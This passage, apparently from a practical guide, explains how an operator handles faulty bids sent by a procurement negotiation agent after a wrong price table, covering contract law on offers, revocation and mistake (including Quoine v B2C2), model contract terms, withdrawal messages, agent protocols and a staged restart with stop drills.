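The result under the CISG, and probably in the United States, therefore depends on whether the revocation arrives at 14:07 or 14:10. Both times are probably early enough in England and normally too late in Germany. Revocation wouldn't recover any of the 90,000 euros at stake if the buyer and all 30 suppliers were German, but it could recover the whole amount if they were all English and the operator reached each supplier before that supplier's acceptance arrived.

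These differences shrink when the seller also uses an agent. If the seller's agent accepts within a second, there is a contract at 14:03 under all four sets of rules, and the operator has had no realistic chance to revoke.

### Acceptance without an email

Under the CISG, a seller can accept an offer by shipping the goods, without sending a reply, if the offer or the parties' usual practice allows this. The acceptance takes effect when the goods ship. US law has a similar rule for orders that ask for prompt shipment. An operator that watches only the agent's mailbox could therefore miss an acceptance made by shipment.

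In Germany, after two businesses negotiate, one may send the other a letter confirming what they supposedly agreed. If the recipient doesn't object promptly, the letter can bind it even if they hadn't reached an agreement. Courts make exceptions when the sender acted in bad faith or the letter differs so much from the discussions that the sender couldn't expect consent. Suppose a supplier writes at 14:30 to confirm "our agreement at 530 euros". If the buyer's agent is off and nobody reads the letter in time to object, the operator may lose the argument that its bid was only an invitation to negotiate.

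### Quoine v B2C2

Once a contract exists, the operator may still be able to argue that its agent's price was a mistake. The leading judgment on mistakes in automated deals is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange left it with hardly any orders from other traders. The exchange's software then began to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether for them. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2's program. Its programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times the going price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

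Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable. The exchange's own rules made completed trades irreversible, and Quoine couldn't override them on its own. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) explains that Quoine was liable even though the trades resulted from a serious error in its software and gave B2C2 a windfall.

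Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. According to Kingsley Napley, the trial court accepted that the customers had honestly believed the exchange would have safeguards against such prices. The majority on appeal considered this a mistake about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades, so it wasn't enough to make the trades void.

No person at B2C2 had chosen to make these particular trades, so the court also had to decide whose knowledge counted, and it chose the programmer's. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of this. The trial court had considered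 only what the programmer knew when writing the program. The Court of Appeal also counted anything the programmer learned afterwards, up to when the contract was formed. B2C2's programmer had wanted to protect the company when data was missing, and the majority found that the programmer did not have the knowledge the test required.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he believed such a trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once.

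An operator that discovers a faulty deal could easily repeat Quoine's error by cancelling the order in its purchasing system and assuming that this ends the matter. If the contract is valid, cancelling may be a breach, so a person should first check whether the contract or the law of mistake allows it.

It is uncertain how a court would apply *Quoine* to a language model. In that case both sides' programs followed fixed rules, so B2C2's programmer could predict when the fallback price would apply. A developer at an AI company can't predict what a buyer's agent will bid. The court should probably examine the state of mind of the person who set the agent's limits instead, though that person won't know the exact bid either. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a machine acts to its Model Law, but decided to leave the question to judges. Some of the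 best-known recent disputes about AI don't answer it. Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns access to Amazon's systems, and a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada concerned wrong information from a chatbot.

### When the supplier should have noticed

Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance's approach. The supplier can't rely on the agent's bid if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. Unlike the test in *Quoine*, Article 8 doesn't require anyone to have set out to exploit the error.

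Quoine's customers might have done better under this rule, since a price 250 times the market rate hardly looks deliberate. But Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have argued that the exchange's rule against reversing trades was such an agreement. Other platforms have rules that allow erroneous trades to be reversed, and UNCITRAL drafted Article 8 to leave such rules in place.

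The 30 faulty bids would probably fail both conditions. A buyer that loads a limit of 530 euros into its agent can reasonably expect bids of up to 530. UNCITRAL's guide also records the view that an unexpected action is one that would have led the buyer to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An overpayment of 6% may not be serious enough to meet that definition. What the supplier knew depends on what it had seen, as these examples for an order of 100,000 boxes show.

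| Bid per thousand boxes | What the supplier knew | Should it have suspected an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 530 euros | It had asked for 540 | Probably not |
| 530 euros | It had asked for 490 | Probably, because buyers rarely bid above the asking price |
| 5,300 euros | Recent deals were at about 480 | Almost certainly |
| 53,000 euros | This is the total for the whole order at 530 | Almost certainly |

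The supplier's last message may be the most useful evidence, because a bid that looks normal for the market can be an obvious mistake in the context of the negotiation.

National law can produce similar results without Article 8. In the English case of *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it had meant a price per piece. There were about three skins to a pound, and the earlier discussions had all used prices per piece. The court held that the buyer must have known about the mistake and therefore couldn't enforce the deal. An agent that puts the price of the whole order in the unit price field makes a similar error.

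German law binds the buyer early but can be more generous about mistakes. Under section 119 of the BGB, a party can cancel a declaration that contained a slip, even if the other side had no reason to notice. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice applied this to an online shop whose software had changed the price of a laptop from 2,650 euros to 245. The buyer has a similar argument if somebody typed 530 into the price table instead of 500, but probably not if somebody worked out 530 from a wrong forecast of paper prices, because a hidden error in a party's own calculation normally isn't enough. The operator should therefore find out how the wrong number got into the table.

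The buyer has to cancel without undue delay after discovering the mistake. It also has to compensate the seller for losses from relying on the deal, such as cardboard bought for the order, but generally not for losses that arise after the seller knew of the mistake. An email at 14:07 can't revoke the offer under German law, but if it explains the error, it may limit the compensation the buyer owes.

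The CISG doesn't settle whether a mistake makes a contract invalid, so national law decides this even in many international sales.

### Wording that keeps the operator free

An operator can avoid many of these uncertainties through the wording of its proposals or of a framework agreement with each supplier. For example, a proposal might state that it is not an offer and that a contract exists only once a named buyer has confirmed it in writing. A supplier that answers "agreed" is then making an offer, which the operator can decline. Article 5 of the Model Law doesn't prevent this, because parties remain free to require a person's involvement.

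In the running example, such a clause would cover the 30 unanswered bids and the four accepted ones, which together put 102,000 euros at stake. It wouldn't undo the two deals already confirmed. The operator's conduct also has to match the clause. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found a binding contract although the parties had negotiated on the basis that only a signed document would bind them. They had agreed the important terms and carried out substantial work, and the court concluded that they had given up the requirement for a signed document. A buyer that accepts deliveries for weeks without confirming could be bound in the same way.

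Short expiry times limit the damage when the operator can't revoke. If every bid lapses 30 minutes after it arrives, the last faulty bid from before the stop will have lapsed by 14:36, even in Germany. Under the CISG, however, a fixed time for acceptance can make an offer irrevocable until that time, so "Valid until 17:00" might prevent the buyer from revoking at 14:07. It would be safer to state that the offer lapses at 17:00 and that the buyer may revoke it at any time before receiving an acceptance.

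In general, a supplier that knows the agent can't approve a deal can't hold the operator to it, but a limit in the agent's private instructions gives little protection. Publishing the price limit would solve this legal problem but ruin the negotiation. A limit on the total value can reveal just as much. If the operator announces that orders above 50,000 euros need approval, a supplier of 100,000 boxes can guess that the operator will pay 500 euros per thousand. A lower threshold that applies to every product, or a limit on contract length, reveals less.

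The parties can also agree on a channel for revocation, such as a shared page that lists every live offer. They might agree that an offer ends when the buyer removes it from the page, and that the supplier must check the page before accepting. The agreement should also state that an acceptance takes effect only when it reaches the buyer, which would remove the doubt about email in the United States. The page must stay available when the agent is off, and both sides need records that prove the time of each change.

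### The ELI draft terms

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation that works on proposals for European law, is preparing model contract terms with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that ELI's governing bodies have not approved. Businesses could put the terms into a framework agreement, or a platform into its rules.

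Like the Model Law, the draft clause on attribution starts from the position that the party using an automated system bears the legal effects of what the system does. It then offers four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome".

| Option | When the operator escapes | Notice to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| A | The action is an unexpected outcome as the contract defines it | None required |
| B | The operator couldn't reasonably have expected the action, and both parties agree to release it | Prompt notice of the objection |
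| C | As in A, but the operator can choose to keep the deal | Prompt notice of either choice |
| D | As in A | Prompt notice, or the operator remains bound |

Option B gives the operator little more than a right to ask, and a supplier with a very good price has no obvious reason to agree. Option C requires a notice but doesn't specify what happens if the operator never sends one. Option D does. For a business that can stop its agent quickly and knows which bids it sent to which suppliers, Option D is probably the most practical, because the supplier soon learns whether the bid still stands.

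The definition of an unexpected outcome matters more than the choice among these options, and the draft contains three versions. The first covers actions outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The second depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected. The third covers actions that deviated from the parameters or objectives the user had set.

None of these versions fits the wrong price table well. The draft terms would protect an operator better against an agent that ignores its instructions than against one that follows wrong instructions. The first version would help if the contract contained the true ceiling of 500 euros, but no buyer wants its supplier to see that figure. Under the second, the supplier could reply that a bid of 530 euros is ordinary when it had asked for 540. The third probably doesn't help, since the agent obeyed the limit its user had set, unless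 a court looks past that limit to the user's broader objective.

Another draft term lets the parties list the systems each may use, which could affect an operator that switches models during an outage. If the backup model isn't on the list, the operator might be in breach. Under another version of the term, it might bear the effects of everything the backup does and have to compensate the other party for its losses. It might also lose the right to object to unexpected outcomes. An operator that signs such a list should include its backup.

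The draft contains no terms on confirmation, expiry or revocation of offers, so the parties have to write these themselves.

### What suppliers may want in return

A supplier that knows the buyer can still back out may concede less. It might hold back its lowest price until the buyer commits, or reserve its production capacity for customers whose bids are binding. Maersk has a person approve the final agreement, so some suppliers are willing to negotiate on these terms, but they might have offered a better price for a binding bid.

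Even a small surcharge can cost more than the protection is worth on an ordinary day. If ten in every 10,000 proposals are faulty and each costs 3,000 euros, as assumed earlier, having a person confirm every deal saves at most about three euros per deal. A supplier surcharge of 0.10 euros per thousand boxes would add ten euros to an order of 100,000. But in a failure like the one at 14:06, the clause would save 102,000 euros if suppliers would otherwise have accepted all the faulty bids. That is as much as the surcharge costs on 10,200 orders.

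The operator could require confirmation only for large or unusual deals, or make each deal final ten minutes after acceptance unless the operator objects. Under the second rule, no faulty deal could have become final before 14:10, because the faulty bids began at 14:00. When the stop came at 14:06, the operator could still have objected to every faulty deal, including the two already confirmed in the original example, though it would have had only about four minutes left to object to the earliest ones. A supplier that takes hours to answer has little reason to charge for a ten-minute wait.

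## Withdrawing proposals in practice

An operator with well-drafted clauses must still tell its suppliers which bids no longer stand. There seems to be no published procedure for doing this with a negotiation agent, so the steps for the running example are mostly common sense. The evidence on how software handles withdrawals comes from an advertising marketplace and from standards for messages between agents or purchasing systems.

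### What to do with the 56 faulty proposals

| Group | Number | At stake (euros) | Action | Deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Received, unanswered | 30 | 90,000 | Withdraw | At once |
| Accepted, not confirmed | 4 | 12,000 | Hold the confirmation, then refuse or review | Within the hour |
| Confirmed | 2 | 6,000 | Ask the supplier to renegotiate | The same day |
| Queued | 20 | 60,000 | Cancel in the queue | Before the gate reopens |

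The queued bids can wait because the outbound gate is holding them and no supplier has seen them. A person should mark them as cancelled but keep the entries as evidence and because their idempotency keys block duplicates after a restart.

Once the purchasing system has stopped confirming deals, a buyer can refuse the four accepted proposals if the contracts depend on confirmation, though it may be worth paying 530 euros for boxes that the factory needs tomorrow. If the contracts don't depend on confirmation, the buyer should treat these deals like the two confirmed ones. Either way, the supplier needs a quick answer, because it may start cutting cardboard once it has written "agreed". Eight other accepted proposals are sound, and a person can confirm those by hand.

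For the two confirmed deals, a buyer should phone the supplier and ask for a price of 500 euros, preferably offering something in return. Paying 50,000 euros fifty days early, for example, costs about 410 euros at 6% interest, which is a cheap concession if it saves 3,000 euros. If the supplier refuses, the operator normally has to honour the deal.

### Which withdrawals go first

Suppose 10 of the 30 unanswered bids went to automated sellers, each with a 10% chance of accepting in any minute, and 20 went to people, each with a 1% chance. Staff can withdraw two bids a minute, so they need 15 minutes to withdraw all 30. All these rates are invented.

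If r is the chance of acceptance per minute, the probability that a seller accepts within k minutes is 1 − (1 − r)^k. Suppose staff withdraw two bids at the end of each minute and start with the automated sellers. Those ten bids stay open for one to five minutes, and the expected number of acceptances among them is

2 × [(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.9²) + … + (1 − 0.9⁵)] ≈ 2.6.

The 20 bids to people stay open for 6 to 15 minutes, which gives

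2 × [(1 − 0.99⁶) + (1 − 0.99⁷) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁵)] ≈ 2.0.

The same calculation works for other orders.

| Order of withdrawal | Automated sellers that accept | People who accept | Total | Overpayment (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 30 within the first minute | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3,600 |
| Automated sellers first | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 13,900 |
| Random order | 5.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 20,300 |
| People first | 7.4 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 25,500 |

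Reaching all 30 within a minute requires prepared messages. Software fills in a template from the log of sent bids, and a person approves the whole batch. Even if that person spends two minutes checking the list first, the expected number of acceptances rises only to 3.3, still fewer than if the bids were withdrawn one by one in the best order.

Delay does as much harm as withdrawing bids in a bad order. If staff spend five minutes looking for the cause before they start with the automated sellers, the expected number of acceptances rises from 4.6 to about 8.5. They can start without knowing the cause if they have a list of bids that look wrong, and in a failure this large nearly all the flagged bids are faulty.

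The right order depends on the acceptance rates. If automated sellers accept with a probability above about 68% a minute, staff should start with the human sellers, because most of the automated ones will have accepted before anyone can reach them. The calculation assumes that the chance of acceptance stays constant, but an automated seller that hasn't answered after five minutes may be waiting for a person and be no more urgent than the others.

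When deals differ in size, staff can multiply the chance of acceptance per minute by the overpayment and start with the highest result. An automated seller with a 10% chance of accepting each minute and an overpayment of 300 euros scores 30, while a person with a 1% chance and an overpayment of 6,000 euros scores 60 and should go first. If the suppliers are in different countries, staff should also multiply by the chance that the withdrawal has legal effect. Most German suppliers would then come last, but they should still get a message because some may agree to drop the deal.

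### The 70 sound bids

The other 70 unanswered bids are sound, but nobody can be sure of that at 14:06. Suppose a sound deal is worth 400 euros more to the buyer than its next best option, and withdrawing a bid loses a quarter of the deals that would have followed. Withdrawing a sound bid then costs 100 euros for every deal it would have produced, while leaving a faulty one open costs 3,000. If q is the chance that a bid contains an undetected fault, withdrawing it makes sense when

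3,000q > 100(1 − q),

or when q is above about 3.2%. The true threshold is probably lower, because suppliers are more likely to accept a bid that is too generous.

An alarm that catches 95% of faults would miss 1.5 of the 30 faulty bids on average. If 15 of the 70 sound bids are for packaging, the missed bids are mixed in with those 15, and an unflagged packaging bid has a 9% chance of being faulty. The 55 bids for other products don't depend on the packaging table, so their chance of a fault is closer to the ordinary one in a thousand. The operator should leave those 55 open and withdraw or suspend the unflagged packaging bids. Once the correct limits are available, rechecking the packaging bids takes a few minutes and makes further withdrawals unnecessary.

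Withdrawing all 70 would cost 3,500 euros if half of them would have led to deals. The 70 suppliers would also learn that something had gone wrong, and some might bargain harder next time or give priority to other customers. There is no good figure for that loss. But if an intruder may have written some of the messages, the risk could easily exceed 3.2% for every bid, and the operator should withdraw all 100.

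### What the message should contain

A withdrawal has to identify the proposal, make clear that it no longer stands and explain what happens next. For example:

> We withdraw our proposal 305-4 for corrugated boxes, sent on 7 October at 14:03. Please do not start work on it. None of our earlier proposals in this negotiation is open for acceptance either. Maria Keller from our purchasing team will contact you by noon tomorrow. Please confirm that you have received this message.

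The part about earlier proposals matters if the agent bid 490 euros before it bid 530. Without that part, the supplier might think that withdrawing the 530 euro bid revives the 490 euro bid. "Proposal" is a safer word than "offer", because a buyer that writes "we withdraw our offer" will find it harder to argue later that the bid was only an invitation to negotiate.

The withdrawal message shouldn't give a cause before anyone knows it. "Our AI made a mistake" would be wrong in the running example, because the agent followed the table it had. The AI supplier could also quote that sentence in a later dispute. "The price was above our limit" reveals roughly where the limit is to the supplier. An invented excuse, such as a cancelled project, is worse than no reason because the supplier may notice when the same buyer asks for the same boxes a week later.

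Under German law, explaining the mistake can help the buyer, but the explanation has to be prompt. The operator can send the neutral message at once and, as soon as it knows what went wrong, send an explanation that a lawyer has checked.

A seller's agent may treat a withdrawal as a bargaining move and reply with a lower price. The reply is harmless while the gate is closed, but people have to be ready for it. Where the channel has a cancel function, staff should use it as well as sending the written message, because fixed code is less likely than an agent to misinterpret a withdrawal.

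### Proof of receipt

The result often depends on when the withdrawal arrived, so the operator needs a record of that time. For email, the best automatic evidence is the code 250 reply from the supplier's server, though a spam filter may have hidden the message from the supplier's staff. Read receipts are less useful because recipients can refuse to send them.

An answer from the supplier is better evidence, so the message asks for one. A phone call often gets an answer faster, but 20 three-minute calls take an hour. Staff should therefore call only about the largest bids and send a short email afterwards to record what both sides said.

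The withdrawal should go through the same channel as the bid. If a seller's agent monitors only a portal, an email to the sales manager won't stop it from accepting. If a message bounces or gets an out-of-office reply, someone has to try another contact at the same company.

### Withdrawing, suspending or replacing

| Action | What the supplier reads | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
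| Withdraw | The proposal no longer stands | The bid is wrong | The supplier loses interest |
| Suspend | Please don't accept until we have checked | The bid is probably sound | The supplier accepts anyway |
| Replace | This proposal takes the place of 305-4 | Somebody has checked the new terms | The new bid has the same fault |

Suspension suits the 15 unflagged packaging bids, since most will turn out to be sound. But a request to wait may not count as a revocation, so a supplier that accepts anyway could have a contract. It is clearer to state that the proposal isn't open for acceptance until the buyer confirms it again. Legally, that is closer to a withdrawal, and it fails in the same cases.

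When one side pauses a negotiation, the other can still change the terms. In Google's software for selling advertising space, a publisher's copy of a proposal stops receiving updates from the marketplace when the publisher opens it for editing, but the buyer can still change the proposal (Google, 2024). If the buyer does, the publisher has to discard its draft to bring in the changes. A negotiation agent that resumed from a suspended draft without checking for changes could respond to outdated terms.

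Replacing a bid looks the most natural to a supplier, because bids change all the time. But the replacement has to wait until a person approves the corrected table, which is too slow for the automated sellers. The new message also has to make clear that it replaces the old one, or the supplier may think it can choose between them.

### Crossing messages and work already done

A supplier's acceptance may arrive just after the operator has sent a withdrawal. Staff should save both messages with their arrival times and avoid confirming or cancelling anything. They can reply that the messages crossed and that somebody will call today, and ask the supplier not to start production before then. The reply should avoid "Thank you for accepting", which could sound like a confirmation, and "there is no contract", which may be wrong.

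Settling a dispute over one order of boxes is often cheaper than finding out who is right. If the two sides meet halfway at 515 euros, the buyer overpays by 1,500 euros, and a few hours of a lawyer's time could cost as much. An operator with 30 such disputes, or one dispute over a five-year contract, should get legal advice before settling.

A supplier may also have acted on the bid before the withdrawal reached it, for example by buying cardboard or turning away another customer. The buyer should ask what the supplier has done, when and at what cost, and ask it to stop any further work. If the supplier spent 1,200 euros on cardboard that it can't use elsewhere, paying for the cardboard costs the buyer 1,800 euros less than honouring the bid. If it spent 8,000, the buyer should probably take the boxes at 530. When the cardboard is a standard type, the simplest solution may be a new order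 at a correct price, so that the supplier loses nothing.

### How platforms represent a withdrawal

Crossing messages cause less trouble on a platform that holds the only live copy of each proposal. Google Ad Manager, which publishers use to sell advertising space, works this way. According to Google's *Terminate negotiation*, the seller can end a negotiation at any time before the buyer accepts, even after requesting acceptance. Nobody can reopen the terminated proposal, but the seller can copy it into a new one.

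Google's *Accept or cancel proposals* explains that a buyer's acceptance has to name the revision of the proposal being accepted. If the platform already holds a later revision, the acceptance fails with an error, so a buyer can't accidentally accept terms that the seller has just replaced. Two companies that negotiate by email could similarly agree that every acceptance must quote the number of the latest proposal.

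The effect of cancelling a negotiation depends on whether the parties had already finalised a deal. If they were renegotiating one, the proposal returns to the finalised version, which restores the old price if the fault arose in the renegotiation. If the faulty price is in the finalised version, cancelling doesn't help, because Google's cancel command for buyers leaves finalised deals in force. The command also doesn't work for private auctions, so a script that uses it to cancel every open negotiation would miss them.

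In Amazon Business' quoting process, the buyer instead asks for quotes and the sellers bid. According to Amazon Business' *Integrated Quoting workflow*, a purchase order follows only after approval in the buyer's own system. A buyer that cancels its request for quotes is therefore probably withdrawing an invitation to bid rather than revoking an offer.

### Cancelling a task between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies work together. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates Google's first release to April 2025 and the final text of version 1.0 to March 2026. One agent, the client, sends a message to another, which may open a task and return the result as an "artifact". If a buyer's agent asks a seller's agent for a quote, the quote is the artifact.

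Cancelling the task doesn't withdraw the terms it produced. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that a request to cancel a task will succeed, and it has no command for withdrawing an artifact. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that a cancelled task can't restart but that clients can still refer to its messages and artifacts. The protocol leaves clients to track which version of an artifact is the latest. A bid of 530 euros would therefore remain on record after the cancellation, with nothing to mark it as withdrawn.

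If the buyer's agent tries to cancel a task that the seller's agent has already finished, perhaps by accepting the bid, it gets an error that the task can't be cancelled. The program should pass this error to a person, since it may be the first sign of a contract. A successful reply doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for a product that uses A2A, warns that the status "canceled" only acknowledges the request and that the agent may still be working. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells clients to expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, so a lack of updates isn't evidence that the agent has stopped either. Sending the cancellation again does no harm, because the standard gives repeated requests the same effect as one.

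A withdrawal over A2A therefore needs its own message. Sending it to a finished task causes an error, as Ghumare points out, but the buyer's agent can start a new exchange in the same conversation and refer to the old task by its number. The A2A Project warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information, so the buyer should ask for an explicit answer and treat the proposal as open until it arrives. The standard permits extensions, and companies that often negotiate over A2A could agree on one that gives each proposal a status such as "open" or "withdrawn".

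The Dataspace Protocol, a standard for negotiating access to data, is closer to what a negotiation agent needs. Under International Data Spaces' *Specification*, either side can send a termination message at any stage without giving a reason, which suits an operator that doesn't yet know the cause. The negotiation changes state only when the other side acknowledges the message, so the acknowledgement also proves receipt. If the two sides' records differ, the negotiation ends and they must start a new one. That rule is safe when a bid is faulty, but it could also end a good negotiation because of a network fault. The protocol allows a company to delete the records of a terminated negotiation, so an operator that expects a dispute has to turn deletion off.

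### Cancelling a purchase order

Standards for electronic purchase orders apply once the buyer has placed an order, so they are useful for the two confirmed deals. Under the advanced ordering rules of Peppol, a network for exchanging purchasing documents, the buyer can propose a change to an order the seller has accepted, and the seller can accept or reject it. Either side may also cancel. In eConnect's *Tutorial*, which covers one service that connects businesses to Peppol, the buyer can cancel only until the seller prepares the order for delivery, and the seller can still reject the cancellation. The buyer's cancellation message is therefore a request, as contract law would normally require for a confirmed deal.

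A buyer that wants the price reduced from 530 to 500 euros should send a change instead of a cancellation. In the document format Peppol uses, a cancellation ends the entire order, according to the definition reproduced by Liquid Technologies. A Norwegian draft of the cancellation message on anskaffelser.dev requires a cancellation note but makes the reference to the original order optional. An operator should prepare a neutral text for the note and always fill in the reference, or the seller may cancel the wrong order.

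Another common format, cXML, uses the same type of message to place, change or cancel an order, labelled "new", "update" or "delete". PunchOut Commerce's *cXML Orders* advises both companies to store the original message's identifier so that a later change or cancellation can refer to it. In Oracle's *cXML 1.2.008 Cancel Order Requests Out*, new and changed orders carry a version number but cancellations don't. If a buyer sends a price correction and then cancels, but the messages arrive in the wrong order, the seller could take the correction to mean the buyer still wants the boxes. A person should therefore check the order's status in the seller's system after cancelling, or phone the seller.

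## Restarting the agent and testing the stop

In the running example, the operator can release 280 of the 400 negotiations five minutes after the stop. The other 120, which are for packaging, have to wait until somebody corrects the price table and deals with the faulty proposals. Even when everything is running again, the operator doesn't know whether the next stop will work, because one emergency is a poor test of it. Most of the evidence on restarts and stop tests comes from agents in general and from official advice to AI developers.

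### Conditions for restarting

| Condition | What it means for the packaging negotiations |
|---|---|
| Somebody has found or contained the cause | The corrected table is live and no program can still read the old one |
| Every proposal has a known stage | The record lists each one as cancelled, withdrawn, open, accepted or confirmed |
| Suppliers have acknowledged the withdrawals, or a buyer is chasing them | Each missing acknowledgement has a buyer's name beside it |
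| Limits and prices are current | A second person has checked them that day |
| A named person approves | A dated note gives the reasons and the remaining risks |

The agent can't resume any negotiation until the cause is under control and someone authorized to restart the agent has approved. The other conditions apply to each negotiation separately. If two suppliers haven't acknowledged a withdrawal, a buyer can keep handling those two negotiations and let the agent resume the rest.

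On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend checking that monitoring, logs, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work before restarting an agent. They also recommend replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They cover agents that depart from their instructions, which the agent in the running example didn't do.

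In the running example, the operator can still usefully replay all 160 proposals from the log through a check that has its own copy of the limits. The check should flag the 56 faulty proposals and pass nearly all of the 104 sound ones. The test has to include the sound proposals because a check that blocked everything would also catch the faulty ones.

### Why saved negotiations need another check

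Suppose a lawyer keeps a packaging negotiation on hold from Wednesday to Friday. On Wednesday, boxes cost about 480 euros per thousand. The agent had bid 480, the supplier had come down from 500 to 495, and the agent planned to bid 485 next. By Friday, paper has become cheaper and other suppliers are quoting 465. If the agent resumes from its saved state and the supplier accepts 485, the operator pays 2,000 euros more for 100,000 boxes than the other suppliers would charge.

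None of the usual alarms would go off, because the bid is below the limit of 500 and close to the average of past bids, and the agent is conceding no more than the supplier did. The supplier already holds a bid of 480 that is also out of date, so a buyer has to decide whether to withdraw it.

This can happen even if the software restores everything perfectly. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot can contain a plan whose assumptions are out of date. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents from saved checkpoints in 1,735 runs on five systems. In 198 of those runs, something outside the agent that the saved state relied on had changed. The tasks were mostly technical computer work, so the share could be quite different for purchasing, where prices change while a negotiation is paused.

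Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on when or where somebody read them, most often the word "now". If the agent noted on Wednesday that a supplier's price was good "until tomorrow" and reads the note on Friday, it may think the price is good until Saturday. The program should save the actual date.

The model may not notice an outdated value by itself. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) gave five agents faulty tool results, including week-old values. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they usually used the wrong data confidently and gave no warning. It is therefore safer to have ordinary code fetch the limit, market price, deadlines and quantity again before each negotiation resumes. If any of them has changed, the code should discard the saved plan and calculate a new bid.

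### Continuing or beginning again

A stopped negotiation can usually resume if both sides agree on where it stands. If their records differ, or the buyer now needs a different product, starting over is simpler, but it can lose concessions the agent has already won. If a supplier has come down from 540 euros per thousand boxes to 495, going back to 540 could cost the buyer 4,500 euros on an order of 100,000. The buyer can avoid much of this risk by asking the supplier to confirm its last price and opening the new negotiation from there.

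The 36 suppliers that received faulty bids are harder to deal with. A supplier that was ready to sell at 490 may now hold out for 530, and reopening the negotiation under a new number won't make it forget the old bid. If the agent resumed at 480, the supplier would see the price drop by 50 euros with no explanation. People should take over these negotiations. If a supplier won't move, the people handling the negotiation can ask other suppliers for quotes, or wait for the next order if the factory has enough boxes. This leaves at most 84 packaging negotiations for the agent, including the 20 whose faulty bids never left the queue.

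Suppliers whose negotiations stopped for only five minutes don't need an explanation. After two days, a short message prevents confusion:

> We are ready to continue negotiation 162. Our bid of 480 euros no longer stands. Your last price was 495 euros per thousand boxes, on 7 October. Is that still your price?

The message doesn't promise a new bid, and the answer gives both sides the same starting point. If a person has been handling the negotiation in the meantime, the message should make clear who now speaks for the buyer. An incident that affected a supplier's own systems calls for more openness. According to National Law Review, the US practices recommend notifying affected parties and sharing a timeline of events with their incident responders.

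### A staged restart

In a joint paper, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend giving a new agent more autonomy in steps, and taking some back if it fails. The same approach suits a restart, and Anthropic also restored its suspended models in stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Write the next message in 20 packaging negotiations, without sending it | A buyer finds no wrong price or outdated fact | A draft above 500 euros, which means the agent stays stopped |
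| Sending with approval | Send messages that a buyer has approved | 40 messages in a row need no correction to the terms | A buyer has to correct a price |
| A few low-value negotiations | Send by itself in ten negotiations worth up to 5,000 euros each | Two working days pass without a fault | One faulty bid, or a message missing from the gate's log |
| The rest | Send by itself in 25 more negotiations each day | All are running | A confirmed fault in the newest group, while five alarms in 100 proposals stop the agent completely |

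Reading drafts is a good way to find a fault that affects many bids. If the wrong table were still in use and made half of the drafts too high, the chance that all 20 drafts would be sound is about one in a million. A fault that affects one bid in a thousand would be missed 98% of the time. The low-value stage limits the cost of such a fault. Overpaying by 6% on an order of 5,000 euros costs 300 euros, so even if all ten deals were faulty, the total would be 3,000 euros, no more than the cost of one faulty deal at 14:06.

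The ten negotiations should involve different suppliers and kinds of box, or they will test only a small part of the price table. Meanwhile, the other 74 can continue with a buyer approving each message. If each negotiation needs one message a day and each check takes two minutes, that is about two and a half hours of work a day.

Only one person or program should send the command to resume. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) had several processes resume the same paused step at once, and in 36 of 40 test configurations every process carried out the action. Two managers who click "resume" at the same moment could therefore send a supplier the same bid twice, unless the queue detects the duplicate.

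### A stop drill

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a shutdown drill for network companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued account update, then withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued work stopped.

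A negotiation agent needs a similar drill with test counterparties. The operator could invent 20 suppliers and give them mailboxes at an outside mail service. Their messages should go through the same gate, queue and mail server as real ones, but the purchasing system must not turn the test deals into real orders. A person outside the purchasing team watches the inboxes and records what arrives.

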